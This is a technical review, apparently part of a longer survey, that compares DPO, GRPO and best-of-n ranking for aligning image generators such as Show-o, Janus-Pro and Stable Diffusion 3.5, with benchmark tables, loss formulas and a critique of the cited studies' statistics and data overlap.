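Majority voting does not work for images because a generator almost never produces the same image twice. Best-of-n sampling therefore needs a scorer. DPO and reinforcement learning also need one, unless people label the images.

*Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of turning a picture into tokens. A separately trained network divides the picture into a grid and replaces each cell with a token, the number of the closest entry in a codebook of visual patterns. If each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 384 by 384 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. The generator predicts the tokens one at a time, row by row from the top left, and a decoder turns them into pixels. As with text, a picture's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the formulas for DPO and GRPO apply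 unchanged.

Janus-Pro and LlamaGen work this way. Show-o starts with every token hidden and fills in many at a time over 18 steps. The probability it assigns to a whole picture depends on the order in which it fills in the tokens, so the sum is only an approximation for Show-o.

### DPO and best-of-20 on Show-o

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, compared DPO with best-of-n on Show-o, using GenEval as the test. Both methods learned from the same collection of labelled pictures:

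1. GPT-4 listed 200 everyday objects with colours, and the team put them into GenEval's six prompt templates. This gave 13,000 prompts, none of them in the test itself.
2. Show-o drew about 50 pictures for each prompt, and the team labelled them as matching the prompt or not.
3. For best-of-n, the team fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on 288,000 labelled examples. The resulting outcome reward model answers yes or no when asked whether a picture matches its prompt. Best-of-20 returns the picture with the highest probability of a yes.
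4. For DPO, the team paired a matching picture with a non-matching one for the same prompt, which gave 10,000 pairs.

Iterative DPO added a second round with 7,000 new pairs generated by the trained model. Another version, reward-guided DPO, also used preferences from the fine-tuned reward model during training.

| Version of Show-o | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Position | Two objects with colours |
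|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one picture | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Best-of-20, reward model without fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Best-of-20, fine-tuned reward model | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Iterative DPO, then best-of-20 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
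| Reward-guided DPO | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Reward-guided DPO, then best-of-20 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The overall score also includes single objects and single colours, which hardly changed. Another table in the paper lists a score of 0.72 for reward-guided DPO without ranking, but every number in that row repeats the row for iterative DPO with best-of-20. The 0.67 shown here is consistent with the category scores reported alongside it.

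Guo and colleagues conclude that DPO matches best-of-20 and that iterative DPO beats it. The gap is too small to support the second claim. GenEval has just over 500 prompts, so with one picture per prompt, a score near 0.6 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.04. Several pictures per prompt would narrow the margin, but scores of 0.62, 0.63 and 0.65 are still hard to tell apart.

The training prompts also inflate most of these results, since both DPO and the fine-tuned reward model were trained on GenEval's own templates. The labels may have come from GenEval's scorer too. *UniGen* (2025), which reuses the prompts, describes labelling images with GenEval's metrics as following the earlier work. The reward model without fine-tuning was not trained on these templates, and it still raised the score by eight points.

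### Counting and position

Ranking was much better than DPO at counting but worse at position. Ranking suits counting because Show-o already drew the right number of objects about half the time, so a batch of 20 usually contained a correct picture. It is also easier to count the objects in a finished picture than to plan a picture with exactly that many. This is an instance of Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is easier than generating.

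The results for position are harder to explain. Show-o placed the objects correctly in 11 per cent of its pictures. If the chance were the same for every prompt, a set of 20 pictures would include a correct one 90 per cent of the time, yet the picture chosen by best-of-20 was correct only 25 per cent of the time. The correct pictures may have been concentrated on a few easy prompts, or the reward model may often have failed to recognise them, since vision-language judges have trouble with relations between objects. DPO depends less on such a judge because it trains the model directly on the labels. The model can also apply what it learns about "left of" from one pair of objects to another.

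The combined results support this reading. Ranking alone raised the position score by 14 points and iterative DPO alone raised it by 29. Together they raised it by 48, more than the sum of the separate gains, because DPO made correct arrangements common enough for the selector to find them. For counting, ranking alone raised the score by 16 points, DPO alone by 4, and the two together by 13, so DPO added nothing to ranking there.

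Across all categories, the two methods improved Show-o by 10 and 12 points separately and by 19 points together, so their gains nearly add up. Combining them requires generating 20 images for every request.

### The same combination on other models

*UniGen* reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that also fills in hidden tokens. DPO raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.73, and ranking 20 pictures then raised it to 0.78. The test used the best four of each 20 pictures, so the ranking result is slightly lower than it would be with only the top one. With the same data, DPO raised Show-o's score from 0.56 to 0.64, and ranking then raised it to 0.66. The paper does not test ranking without DPO, so these figures show only that ranking still helps after DPO.

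UniGen's results improved when it judged its own pictures by breaking the prompt into separate questions, answering each one and averaging the answers. It needed 500 steps of extra training to learn this. Judging with a single yes-or-no question about the whole picture did not improve them.

Both gains were smaller on DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts. There, DPO added 2.1 points out of 100 and ranking added 0.3. DPO on the GenEval-style prompts alone produced the whole ten-point rise on GenEval but only 0.7 points on DPG-Bench. Most of the remaining improvement on DPG-Bench came from adding pairs with longer and more varied prompts.

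Guo and colleagues also tried their methods on two models that predict tokens in order:

| Method | LlamaGen | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-20, reward model without fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Best-of-20, fine-tuned reward model | 0.39 | 0.89 |

DPO was slightly ahead on the weak model, and best-of-20 was clearly ahead on the strong one, Janus-Pro. This fits the theory, since Janus-Pro draws a correct picture much more often. Best-of-20 improved Janus-Pro's counting score most, from 0.59 to 0.82. It also raised the position score from 0.79 to 0.91, so this reward model can judge positions when the pictures are good enough.

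### Scoring half-drawn pictures

A process reward model could in principle save computation by dropping bad pictures early. Guo and colleagues tested one on Show-o, using it to score the candidates at each of the 18 steps and continuing from the best. Without fine-tuning, the reward model left the GenEval score at 0.53. Fine-tuning it on 300,000 partial pictures raised the score only to 0.55. According to Guo and colleagues, early pictures are too blurred to judge, and later ones, which all descend from the same partial picture, look too much alike for the choice to matter.

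The training labels may have been part of the problem. The team completed each partial picture in four ways and labelled it as promising if any of the four was correct. A partial picture with a 30 per cent chance of success would get a positive label 76 per cent of the time, so the labels barely distinguish a fair chance of success from a good one.

Their answer is PARM, the potential assessment reward model, which does three things:

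1. At each step it judges whether the picture is clear enough to assess. If not, it waits for the next step.
2. Once the picture is clear, it judges whether the picture can still become a good one, and abandons it if not.
3. It scores the finished pictures that remain and returns the best. If none remain, it falls back on the candidate it had rejected with the least confidence.

Show-o's pictures usually become clear between steps 8 and 12. PARM therefore makes one early decision, when the picture is clear enough to judge, instead of 18 mostly useless ones. It also keeps the candidates separate, so the final choice is between pictures that differ. With 20 candidates, PARM scored 0.67 on Show-o, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary outcome reward model, and 0.91 on Janus-Pro, compared with 0.89. When PARM was used both to guide DPO and to rank the results, Show-o reached 0.77, the best score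 in the study.

A later version, PARM++, describes what is wrong with the chosen picture, and Show-o uses the description to redraw it, up to three times. Show-o first had to be trained to follow such corrections, which lowered its own score from 0.53 to 0.51. The final score was 0.70, which is 0.03 higher than PARM achieved with the original model.

Models that draw row by row pose a different problem, because a half-finished picture is sharp but incomplete. In an example from Park and colleagues, a model asked for eight bears often runs out of room if it draws the first one large at the top. Their method, GridAR, draws several versions of the top quarter and rejects only those that can no longer satisfy the prompt, such as one that already has too many objects. It does not keep a fixed number of the best, because a good candidate may not show all the requested objects yet.

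On Janus-Pro, GridAR with four candidates scored 14.4 per cent higher than best-of-8 on an extended version of T2I-CompBench and took 25.6 per cent less time. Most of the advantage came from using a vision-language model to look at the partial pictures and rewrite the prompt to plan the rest, for example "three on top and five on the bottom". Without the rewriting, the average score was 0.475, below the 0.493 of ordinary best-of-8.

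Token order also affects how well search works. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two generators with the same training data, architecture and training computation. One used ordinary grid tokens, while the other used tokens that first describe the whole picture roughly and then add detail. Best-of-n improved both about equally. Choosing among partial pictures gave large gains with the coarse-to-fine tokens but almost none with grid tokens, for which best-of-n was the best use of a given amount of computation. The failure of step-by-step scoring is therefore partly due to the tokens. With enough computation, the search also exploited weaknesses in the scorer.

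### DPO against GRPO on Janus-Pro

Tong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PARM, added reinforcement learning to the comparison. They trained Janus-Pro with DPO and with GRPO on the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, using the same reward models and four pictures per prompt. GRPO generated its pictures during training, while DPO used the best and worst of four generated beforehand. With most rewards, each run took about three hours, so computing time was matched too. This is one of the best-controlled comparisons of the two methods on any multimodal model.

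T2I-CompBench was the in-domain test, and GenEval, which uses short template prompts, was the out-of-domain test. ImageReward, like HPS, was trained on human comparisons of generated images. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model trained to score generated images. The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which the reward model was used to pick one of four images from Janus-Pro without further training. All scores are out of 100.

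| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, best-of-4 without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 82.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| Reward model from the Show-o study | 53.1 | 55.1 | – | – | – |
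| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 | – |

DPO scored higher than GRPO in-domain with all five rewards, by 5.0 points on average. GRPO scored higher out-of-domain with all four rewards tested there, by 1.25 points on average. The paper's headline figures are larger because most are relative. Its figure for DPO's average in-domain lead, 11.53 per cent, exceeds its figure for the largest lead, 7.8 per cent, because the first is relative and the second is in points. GRPO's largest out-of-domain lead, given as 2.42 per cent, is 1.9 points.

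A lead of one or two points on GenEval could be noise, but the differences in category scores are more consistent. With every reward, GRPO scored higher than DPO on counting (by 6 to 19 points) and position (by 4 to 12), while DPO scored higher on giving two objects the right colours (by 3 to 10). DPO scored below the original model on position in all four cases and on counting in three.

On Show-o, by contrast, DPO's largest gain was in position. The difference probably comes from the labels. The Show-o pairs included prompts about position, with labels for whether the picture satisfied them, whereas HPS gives one score for general appeal and fit to the prompt. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *T2I-R1* that using HPS as the only reward for GRPO did little for relations between objects.

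The choice of reward model mattered more for DPO than for GRPO out-of-domain, where GenEval scores varied by 2.7 points for DPO and 1.8 for GRPO. Tong and colleagues also point out that HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward rank in the same order for DPO, GRPO and best-of-4. They suggest that if a reward model works on new kinds of prompts, the policy trained with it will too. The suggestion is reasonable, but it rests on three reward models, two of which are nearly tied. UnifiedReward was the best reward model for new prompts but gave GRPO its lowest in-domain score.

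### More samples, prompts and rounds

With HPS as the reward, the team then varied one setting at a time:

| Setting | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (4 samples, 5,600 prompts) | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| 8 samples per prompt | 51.1 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| 12 samples | 51.9 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| 16 samples | 52.0 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
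| Twice the prompts | 50.7 | 54.1 | 80.3 | 78.9 |
| Three times the prompts | 51.1 | 54.3 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| One further round | 50.7 | 55.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| Two further rounds | 51.3 | 55.2 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Three further rounds | 51.5 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

The paper gives 55.17 as the GenEval score for DPO with eight samples. This is evidently a copying error, because 55.17 is also that model's T2I-CompBench score. The six GenEval category scores average 79.2, which is consistent with the 1.52 per cent gain reported in the text.

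Drawing more samples per prompt improved GRPO's in-domain results, as expected, since it gives a better estimate of the group average. DPO did best with eight samples and got worse on both tests at 16. The best and worst of 16 pictures differ more in quality than the best and worst of four, but they are also the pictures the reward model is most likely to score wrongly. DPO then learns from those errors, much as best-of-n with a flawed selector gets worse when $n$ grows too large.

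Adding new prompts, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of the originals, improved DPO's results on both tests. With three times as many prompts, DPO led GRPO out-of-domain as well as in-domain, by 79.3 to 78.2 out-of-domain. GRPO therefore generalises better at the base setting, but not at every setting in the study. Repeated rounds of DPO gave its highest in-domain score with HPS, with most of the gain in the first extra round, but improved GenEval results only slightly.

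### Best-of-4 against the trained models

Tong and colleagues used best-of-4 only to rate the reward models, but it scored higher on GenEval than every model they trained. Even with HPS, the weakest of the three selectors, best-of-4 reached 82.1, while the highest score after training was 81.0, from GRPO with UnifiedReward. With the same reward models, best-of-4 gained 4.1 to 6.5 points over the original model, GRPO gained 1.1 to 3.0, and DPO ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 2.0.

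The settings appear to match, since the base model, benchmark and reward models are the same and training also used four pictures per prompt. The best-of-4 results are reported without a single-picture score, so the comparison assumes the same starting point of 78.0. Janus-Pro exists in two sizes, and the scores before training suggest that the 7-billion-parameter version was used. They are within about two points of Jiang and colleagues' scores for that version on every part of T2I-CompBench, whereas *UniGen* lists the smaller version at only 0.73 on GenEval.

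The category labels in the best-of-4 table are probably out of order. With the labels as printed, selection with HPS would have lowered the score for colours from 88 to 68 and raised counting from 54 to 77. If the labels are shifted by one column, colours stay at 88, counting rises to 71, and most of the gain comes from counting, as it did on Show-o. The overall averages are the same either way.

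Park and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied best-of-8 sampling to Janus-Pro-7B, with Qwen2.5-VL as the selector. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.79 to 0.86, and its counting score rose from 0.59 to 0.76.

Best-of-4 requires about four times as much generation per request, and ranking might also have improved the trained models' results, which the study did not test. The comparison also favours best-of-n because GenEval's prompts were unlike the training prompts. The order is different on T2I-CompBench. Best-of-8 in the experiments of Park and colleagues gained 18 points for colour, 7 for shape and 12 for texture. DPO with HPS gained 22, 30 and 27 points, and GRPO gained 14, 19 and 23. The starting scores and the selectors differed, but the gaps for shape and texture are large. Janus-Pro seems to draw the requested shapes and textures too rarely for eight attempts to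 be enough.

Training on prompts like GenEval's also closes the gap on that benchmark. *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports a GenEval score of 0.87 for Janus-Pro-7B after GRPO on 50,000 prompts from GenEval's generator, with GenEval's scorer as the reward. A single image from that model scores about as well as the best of eight from the original. Its average on T2I-CompBench was about 44, well below the 48 to 53 reached with GRPO on that benchmark's prompts. For these models, training works better than ranking on the kinds of prompt used in training, but ranking works better on other kinds.

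### Whether GRPO had a fair trial

GRPO usually runs for longer than three hours and with groups larger than four. Matching the computing time was fair in one sense, but it may have stopped GRPO while it was still improving.

Longer training does not clearly change the in-domain result. Going from four samples to 16 brought GRPO 1.5 points, less than half of DPO's initial lead of 3.4. Jiang and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B with GRPO for about 16 hours on eight H800 GPUs, with groups of eight. Their full method has the model write a plan in words before it draws. A version without the plan is closer to the three-hour runs:

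| Training of Janus-Pro | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, about 3 hours, HPS | 77.4 | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| GRPO, longer run, combined rewards | 77.5 | 58.5 | 74.5 |
| DPO, about 3 hours, HPS | 85.3 | 64.7 | 76.1 |

The longer run did better than the short one but scored below DPO in every column. Its reward combined HPS with an object detector and a model that answers questions about the picture, so the comparison is only approximate.

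On GenEval, however, GRPO scored higher, reaching 0.87 with GenEval-style prompts, compared with 0.83 for DPO in the Show-o team's test on Janus-Pro. But GRPO had 50,000 prompts and used the test's own scorer as its reward, while the DPO run used a single round. A long run of both methods with the same prompts and scorer would settle the matter, but no such study seems to have appeared.

Another possible explanation is that DPO changed Janus-Pro more in three hours, which would raise the scores on familiar prompts and put other abilities at risk. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, as Tang and colleagues did for text, would test this.

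Later work on these generators has focused on improving GRPO. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the models that have adopted reinforcement learning. *STAGE* (2025) aims to make GRPO more stable and reports that ordinary GRPO sometimes produces worse pictures than the original Janus-Pro.

Benchmark scores can hide such damage. Jiang and colleagues asked eight graduate students to rank pictures from four GRPO models by appearance alone, with three points for first place and none for last. The two models trained on combined rewards averaged 1.9 and 2.1 points. One of the models trained on a single reward averaged only 0.2, although its benchmark scores were well above the original Janus-Pro's. Tong and colleagues report no human ratings, so DPO's higher in-domain scores could hide a similar loss.

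GRPO can also make a model's pictures more alike. When Jiang and colleagues trained without the written plan, the effective number of different pictures among ten for the same prompt fell from 7.0 to 6.3, whereas with the plan it rose to 8.2. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) tries another remedy, replacing the usual KL divergence penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model.

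## Experiments on diffusion and flow models for images and video

DPO scored higher than GRPO on Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, when the prompts were like those used in training. But GRPO beat every version of DPO tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model. Part of the difference could come from the methods themselves, because diffusion and flow models need modified versions of both DPO and GRPO.

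Calculating the probability of a finished picture takes too much computation. A diffusion model adds fresh randomness at each step, so many paths can end in the same picture, and the picture's probability is the sum over all of them. In a flow model, the starting noise fixes the whole path, but calculating how densely the paths are packed around a given picture still takes too much computation.

### Diffusion-DPO: comparing denoising errors

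Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the problem by using the task on which these models are trained. For a flow model, training mixes a picture $y$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,\varepsilon$$

The network $v_\theta$ sees the mixture and the prompt and predicts $\varepsilon - y$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Its denoising error is the squared distance between prediction and truth:

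$$e_\theta(y) = \big\| (\varepsilon - y) - v_\theta(y_t, t) \big\|^2$$

The step from DPO to this error has four parts, which *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

1. The method assigns the reward to the whole path from noise to picture. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, and each of these is easy to compute.
2. For a stored picture, nobody knows the path, and reconstructing it with the model is expensive. The method adds random noise to the picture instead.
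3. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so the average loss over single steps is at least as large as the loss for the whole path. Training can therefore pick one random step per pair and still push down an upper bound on the loss it cares about.
4. For a single step, the log-probability ratio is proportional to the amount by which the policy's denoising error is lower than the reference model's.

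With $d(y) = e_\theta(y) - e_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the loss, which *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives in an equivalent form, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta'\,[\,d(y_c) - d(y_r)\,]\big)$$

where $\beta'$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the chosen step. Suppose $\beta'$ is 2,000. If training lowers the error on the chosen picture by 0.0001 and raises it on the rejected one by 0.00015, the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

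The loss is the same if the error on the chosen picture rises by 0.0001 and the error on the rejected one rises by 0.00035. The model has then become worse at denoising a picture people liked, much as DPO on text can make both answers less likely. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of Diffusion-DPO, which can widen the margin without preserving the preferred picture.

Newer versions of the loss do not outperform older ones on every measure. *ToPO* (2026) compares its own version with Diffusion-DPO in three matched runs, each using the same checkpoint, the same data and 500 updates per method. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO had the higher average on all five automatic scores. With the larger SDXL, ToPO had the higher average on three scores and Diffusion-DPO on the other two.

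### Flow-GRPO: making the path random

GRPO needs a policy that can do different things in the same situation and a probability for each of them. A deterministic flow model offers neither once it has its starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced its fixed path with a random one. If $x_t$ is the current noisy image, $h$ the length of a step and $z$ fresh random noise, the new rule is

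$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;z$$

With $\sigma_t = 0$ this is the ordinary deterministic step. The last term adds noise, and the term with $\sigma_t^2$ corrects for it, so the images at each stage have the same distribution as with the deterministic step. In a check with 40 steps, the random and deterministic versions gave pictures that looked the same.

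Each step now draws the next image from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes. That makes denoising a sequence of actions with known probabilities. GRPO then works as it does for text, except that it assigns the finished image's advantage to each denoising step instead of each token. The KL penalty is simple to compute, because for two normal distributions of equal variance it depends only on the distance between their means.

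Two settings had a large effect on the speed of training:

- **Number of steps.** Pictures made in 10 steps instead of 40 show colour drift and blurred detail, but GRPO only has to compare them with one another. The shorter paths made training more than four times as fast with no loss of final reward. The trained model still uses 40 steps when it serves a request.
- **Amount of noise.** With too little randomness the pictures in a group were too similar and the reward rose slowly. With too much they fell apart, the reward was zero and training failed.

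Giving every step the same advantage is crude, because early steps determine the layout and later ones the detail. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes several fixes. One of them, TreeGRPO, splits a path partway through, so the resulting images share their early steps and any difference in reward must come from the steps after the split. It trained 2.4 times as fast.

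### Four update rules on the same number of pictures

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with three other methods that learn from scored pictures. All four started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and generated groups of the same size (24 in the main experiments). One task used PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, and the other used GenEval's rules for objects, counts, colours and positions. Each of the other three methods had an offline version, which took all its pictures from the original model, and an online version, which switched to a newer copy of the policy every 40 steps.

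| Method | What it learns from in each group | Lowers the probability of bad pictures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | The best picture | No | Improved over time |
| Reward-weighted regression | All pictures, with more weight on better ones | No | Did not improve |
| DPO | The best and the worst | Yes | Improved; the online version came second overall |
| Flow-GRPO | All pictures | Yes | Highest reward |

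The ranking was similar on both tasks. The paper plots the other methods' rewards as curves without listing final scores, so the size of GRPO's lead is hard to state. In its main runs, Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.7 to 23.3 and GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95.

The failure of reward-weighted regression shows that learning from the whole group isn't enough. The method trains the model to imitate every picture, with weights proportional to the exponential of the reward. For four pictures with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and no further scaling, the weights are 18, 22, 27 and 33 per cent. The model therefore still learns to reproduce the worst picture, whereas DPO and GRPO both push the model away from it.

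Online DPO did better than offline DPO, as it did in the text experiments of Tang and colleagues. It was also sensitive to $\beta$, and training collapsed when $\beta$ was too small. Liu and colleagues searched over $\beta$ for online DPO, so the version that GRPO outperformed was tuned.

The comparison is less equal in other respects. GRPO's loss covers every denoising step of every picture in the group, while DPO's covers two pictures, so a GRPO update takes more computation. The competing online methods may also have been training on pictures generated up to 40 training steps earlier.

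### A fast start for DPO, then a decline

A later experiment suggests that the best-performing method depends on when training stops. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained FUDOKI, which represents a picture as 576 tokens, as Janus-Pro does. But FUDOKI generates the picture like a flow model, starting from random tokens and revising all of them in parallel at each step.

The team derived the probability of each revision step and used it for both GRPO and online DPO. PickScore was the reward, and DPO trained on the best and worst pictures in each group. DPO's reward rose faster at first but began to fall steadily after 700 steps. GRPO's kept rising and reached 23.0 after 6,300 steps, up from 20.9 before training.

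DPO also took less time per step. Based on the team's timings, its first 700 steps took about 5.9 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 9.0 hours for 700 GRPO steps. A developer with only a few hours of computing time might therefore have preferred DPO. GRPO needed 29 hours to reach 22.5 and about 81 to reach 23.0.

Unstable training is a likely cause of the decline. The score that fell was the reward itself, which rules out over-optimisation. In this version of DPO, the reference model is a recent copy of the policy, so nothing keeps the policy close to the original model. The team reports a single value of $\beta$, taken from Liu and colleagues, and a larger one might have prevented the decline. GRPO also ran without a KL penalty to the original model, but it stayed stable.

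GRPO could fail just as badly when it used a poor estimate of the probabilities. Two versions that used only the start and end of the path both collapsed.

### Why DPO won on Janus-Pro and lost here

The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Tong and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Janus-Pro, tokens in order | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, continuous flow | FUDOKI, flow over tokens |
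| Pictures per prompt | 4, with tests up to 16 | 24 | 24 |
| DPO data | Stored, with tests of further rounds | Stored and fresh | Fresh |
| Reward | Preference models and task tools | PickScore; GenEval's rules | PickScore |
| Length of GRPO run | About 3 hours | About 2,000 GPU-hours for GenEval | About 645 GPU-hours |
| Higher reward or in-domain score | DPO | GRPO | DPO early, GRPO later |

GRPO eventually outperformed DPO on FUDOKI, which also works with tokens, so tokens alone do not explain DPO's success on Janus-Pro. DPO's weaker results on Stable Diffusion are also unlikely to be due to denoising errors giving only a bound on the true loss. Liu, He and Li describe a systematic comparison in which reinforcement learning worked much better with such a bound than with exact step probabilities.

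**Reward.** GRPO beat DPO with both a learned preference model and fixed rules as the reward, and DPO beat GRPO on Janus-Pro with five different rewards, so the type of reward does not explain the reversal. It may affect the margin, because GRPO uses the size of the differences in reward, whereas DPO uses only their order. For example, the GenEval reward in Flow-GRPO gives partial credit, such as 0.75 for a picture with five giraffes instead of four.

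Fresh data help DPO but don't determine whether it outperforms GRPO. On Stable Diffusion, online DPO did better than offline DPO but worse than GRPO. On Janus-Pro, DPO outperformed GRPO even with stored pairs, though the pairs had little time to become outdated in a three-hour run.

FUDOKI's results support training length as an explanation, since DPO led early but fell behind later. However, DPO kept its in-domain lead on Janus-Pro after three further rounds. Length alone may matter only in runs much longer than those.

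**Group size** has the best support, because Tong and colleagues varied it within one experiment. DPO's in-domain lead was 3.4 points with four pictures per prompt, 4.1 with eight, 2.5 with twelve and 0.9 with sixteen. If the trend continued, GRPO would be ahead at 24, the group size in both experiments that GRPO won. The likely reasons, given earlier, are that larger groups give GRPO a better group average and increase the scoring error in DPO's extreme pairs.

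The most plausible account is that DPO does well in short runs with small groups, and GRPO overtakes it as training length and group size increase. No experiment has varied the two together on one model, so this is an inference from three studies.

A method that combines the two gives it some support. Direct group preference optimisation (DGPO), the subject of *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization*, keeps the form of the Diffusion-DPO loss but applies it to a whole group of fresh pictures. With the GRPO advantages $A_i$, the loss can be written as

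$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DGPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta' \sum_{i} A_i\, d(y_i)\Big)$$

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO when one picture's reward is subtracted from the other's. For a group of two pictures with different rewards, the advantages are −1 and 1, and the formula becomes ordinary Diffusion-DPO on a newly generated pair.

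DGPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 97 per cent on GenEval and trained nearly 30 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. The paper argues that GRPO succeeds more because of the comparison within the group than because of its policy-gradient formula. The result fits that view, but some of the speed comes from not needing random paths, which lets DGPO use the faster deterministic sampler and train on single steps.

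*DiffusionNFT* (2025) also does not use random paths, and reports being up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It treats a picture with a reward of 0.8 as 80 per cent a good example and 20 per cent a bad one, and moves the model towards the good examples and away from the bad. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning on selected samples, which discards the bad ones. Flow-GRPO's 2025 lead over online DPO is now dated, because the best current methods share features with both.

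### Ranking and search when the model is used

The GenEval results give a rough idea of how many pictures best-of-n would need to match Flow-GRPO. Suppose every prompt in a category is equally hard and the selector never makes a mistake:

| GenEval task | Original, one picture | After Flow-GRPO, one picture | Pictures the original would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 78% | 99% | 4 |
| Counting | 50% | 95% | 5 |
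| Colours | 81% | 92% | 2 |
| Position | 24% | 99% | 17 |
| Two objects with colours | 52% | 86% | 3 |

These numbers are too low because real prompts differ in difficulty. In Bhatnagar's comparison on the same Stable Diffusion model, described earlier, about a quarter of the prompts had no correct picture among the 16 generated, even when GenEval's own scorer made the selection.

That is also the most closely matched comparison of ranking and training. Ranking did better when the same scorer was used for selection, the GRPO reward and the test, while GRPO did better when the selector was separate and people judged the results. The choice between them depends heavily on whether a reliable selector exists for users' requests.

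Search can improve on plain best-of-n by spending less on bad candidates. For a deterministic flow model, drawing $n$ pictures means drawing $n$ starting noises, and nothing can branch off later. Liu, He and Li list several ways to do more:

- TTSnap scores unfinished pictures with a reward model that takes their remaining noise into account, and drops poor candidates early. It reports an improvement of more than 16 per cent.
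- GLASS Flows trains no new picture model, but draws each intermediate step at random in a way that fits the model's learned paths better than plain noise does. Search can then branch partway through and favour the better branches.
- Diamond Maps compresses such a random path into a single step, which makes each candidate cheap.

These results do not show whether search beats training, because the survey does not compare search with a trained policy using the same model and reward.

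### Higher rewards and worse pictures

Researchers who train image generators usually call over-optimisation "reward hacking". Liu and colleagues measured the damage by training with and without the KL penalty and scoring pictures for an unrelated set of prompts. Their measures included DeQA, a model that rates visible quality, including flaws such as distortion and damaged texture.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
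|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | GenEval 0.63; PickScore 21.7 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval reward, no KL penalty | GenEval 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval reward, with KL penalty | GenEval 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore reward, no KL penalty | PickScore 23.4 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore reward, with KL penalty | PickScore 23.3 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With GenEval's rules as the reward, the penalty prevented a severe loss of quality without lowering the final score, though it slowed training. With PickScore, quality was maintained without the penalty, but different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. The scores in the table don't measure this loss of variety because each rates one picture at a time.

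DPO might be less prone to this loss of variety. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) shows that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the policy fails to generate some of the images that the optimal policy would. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises a policy less for generating only a few of the good outputs. This is only a prediction, because the experiments above did not compare the variety of images after DPO and GRPO.

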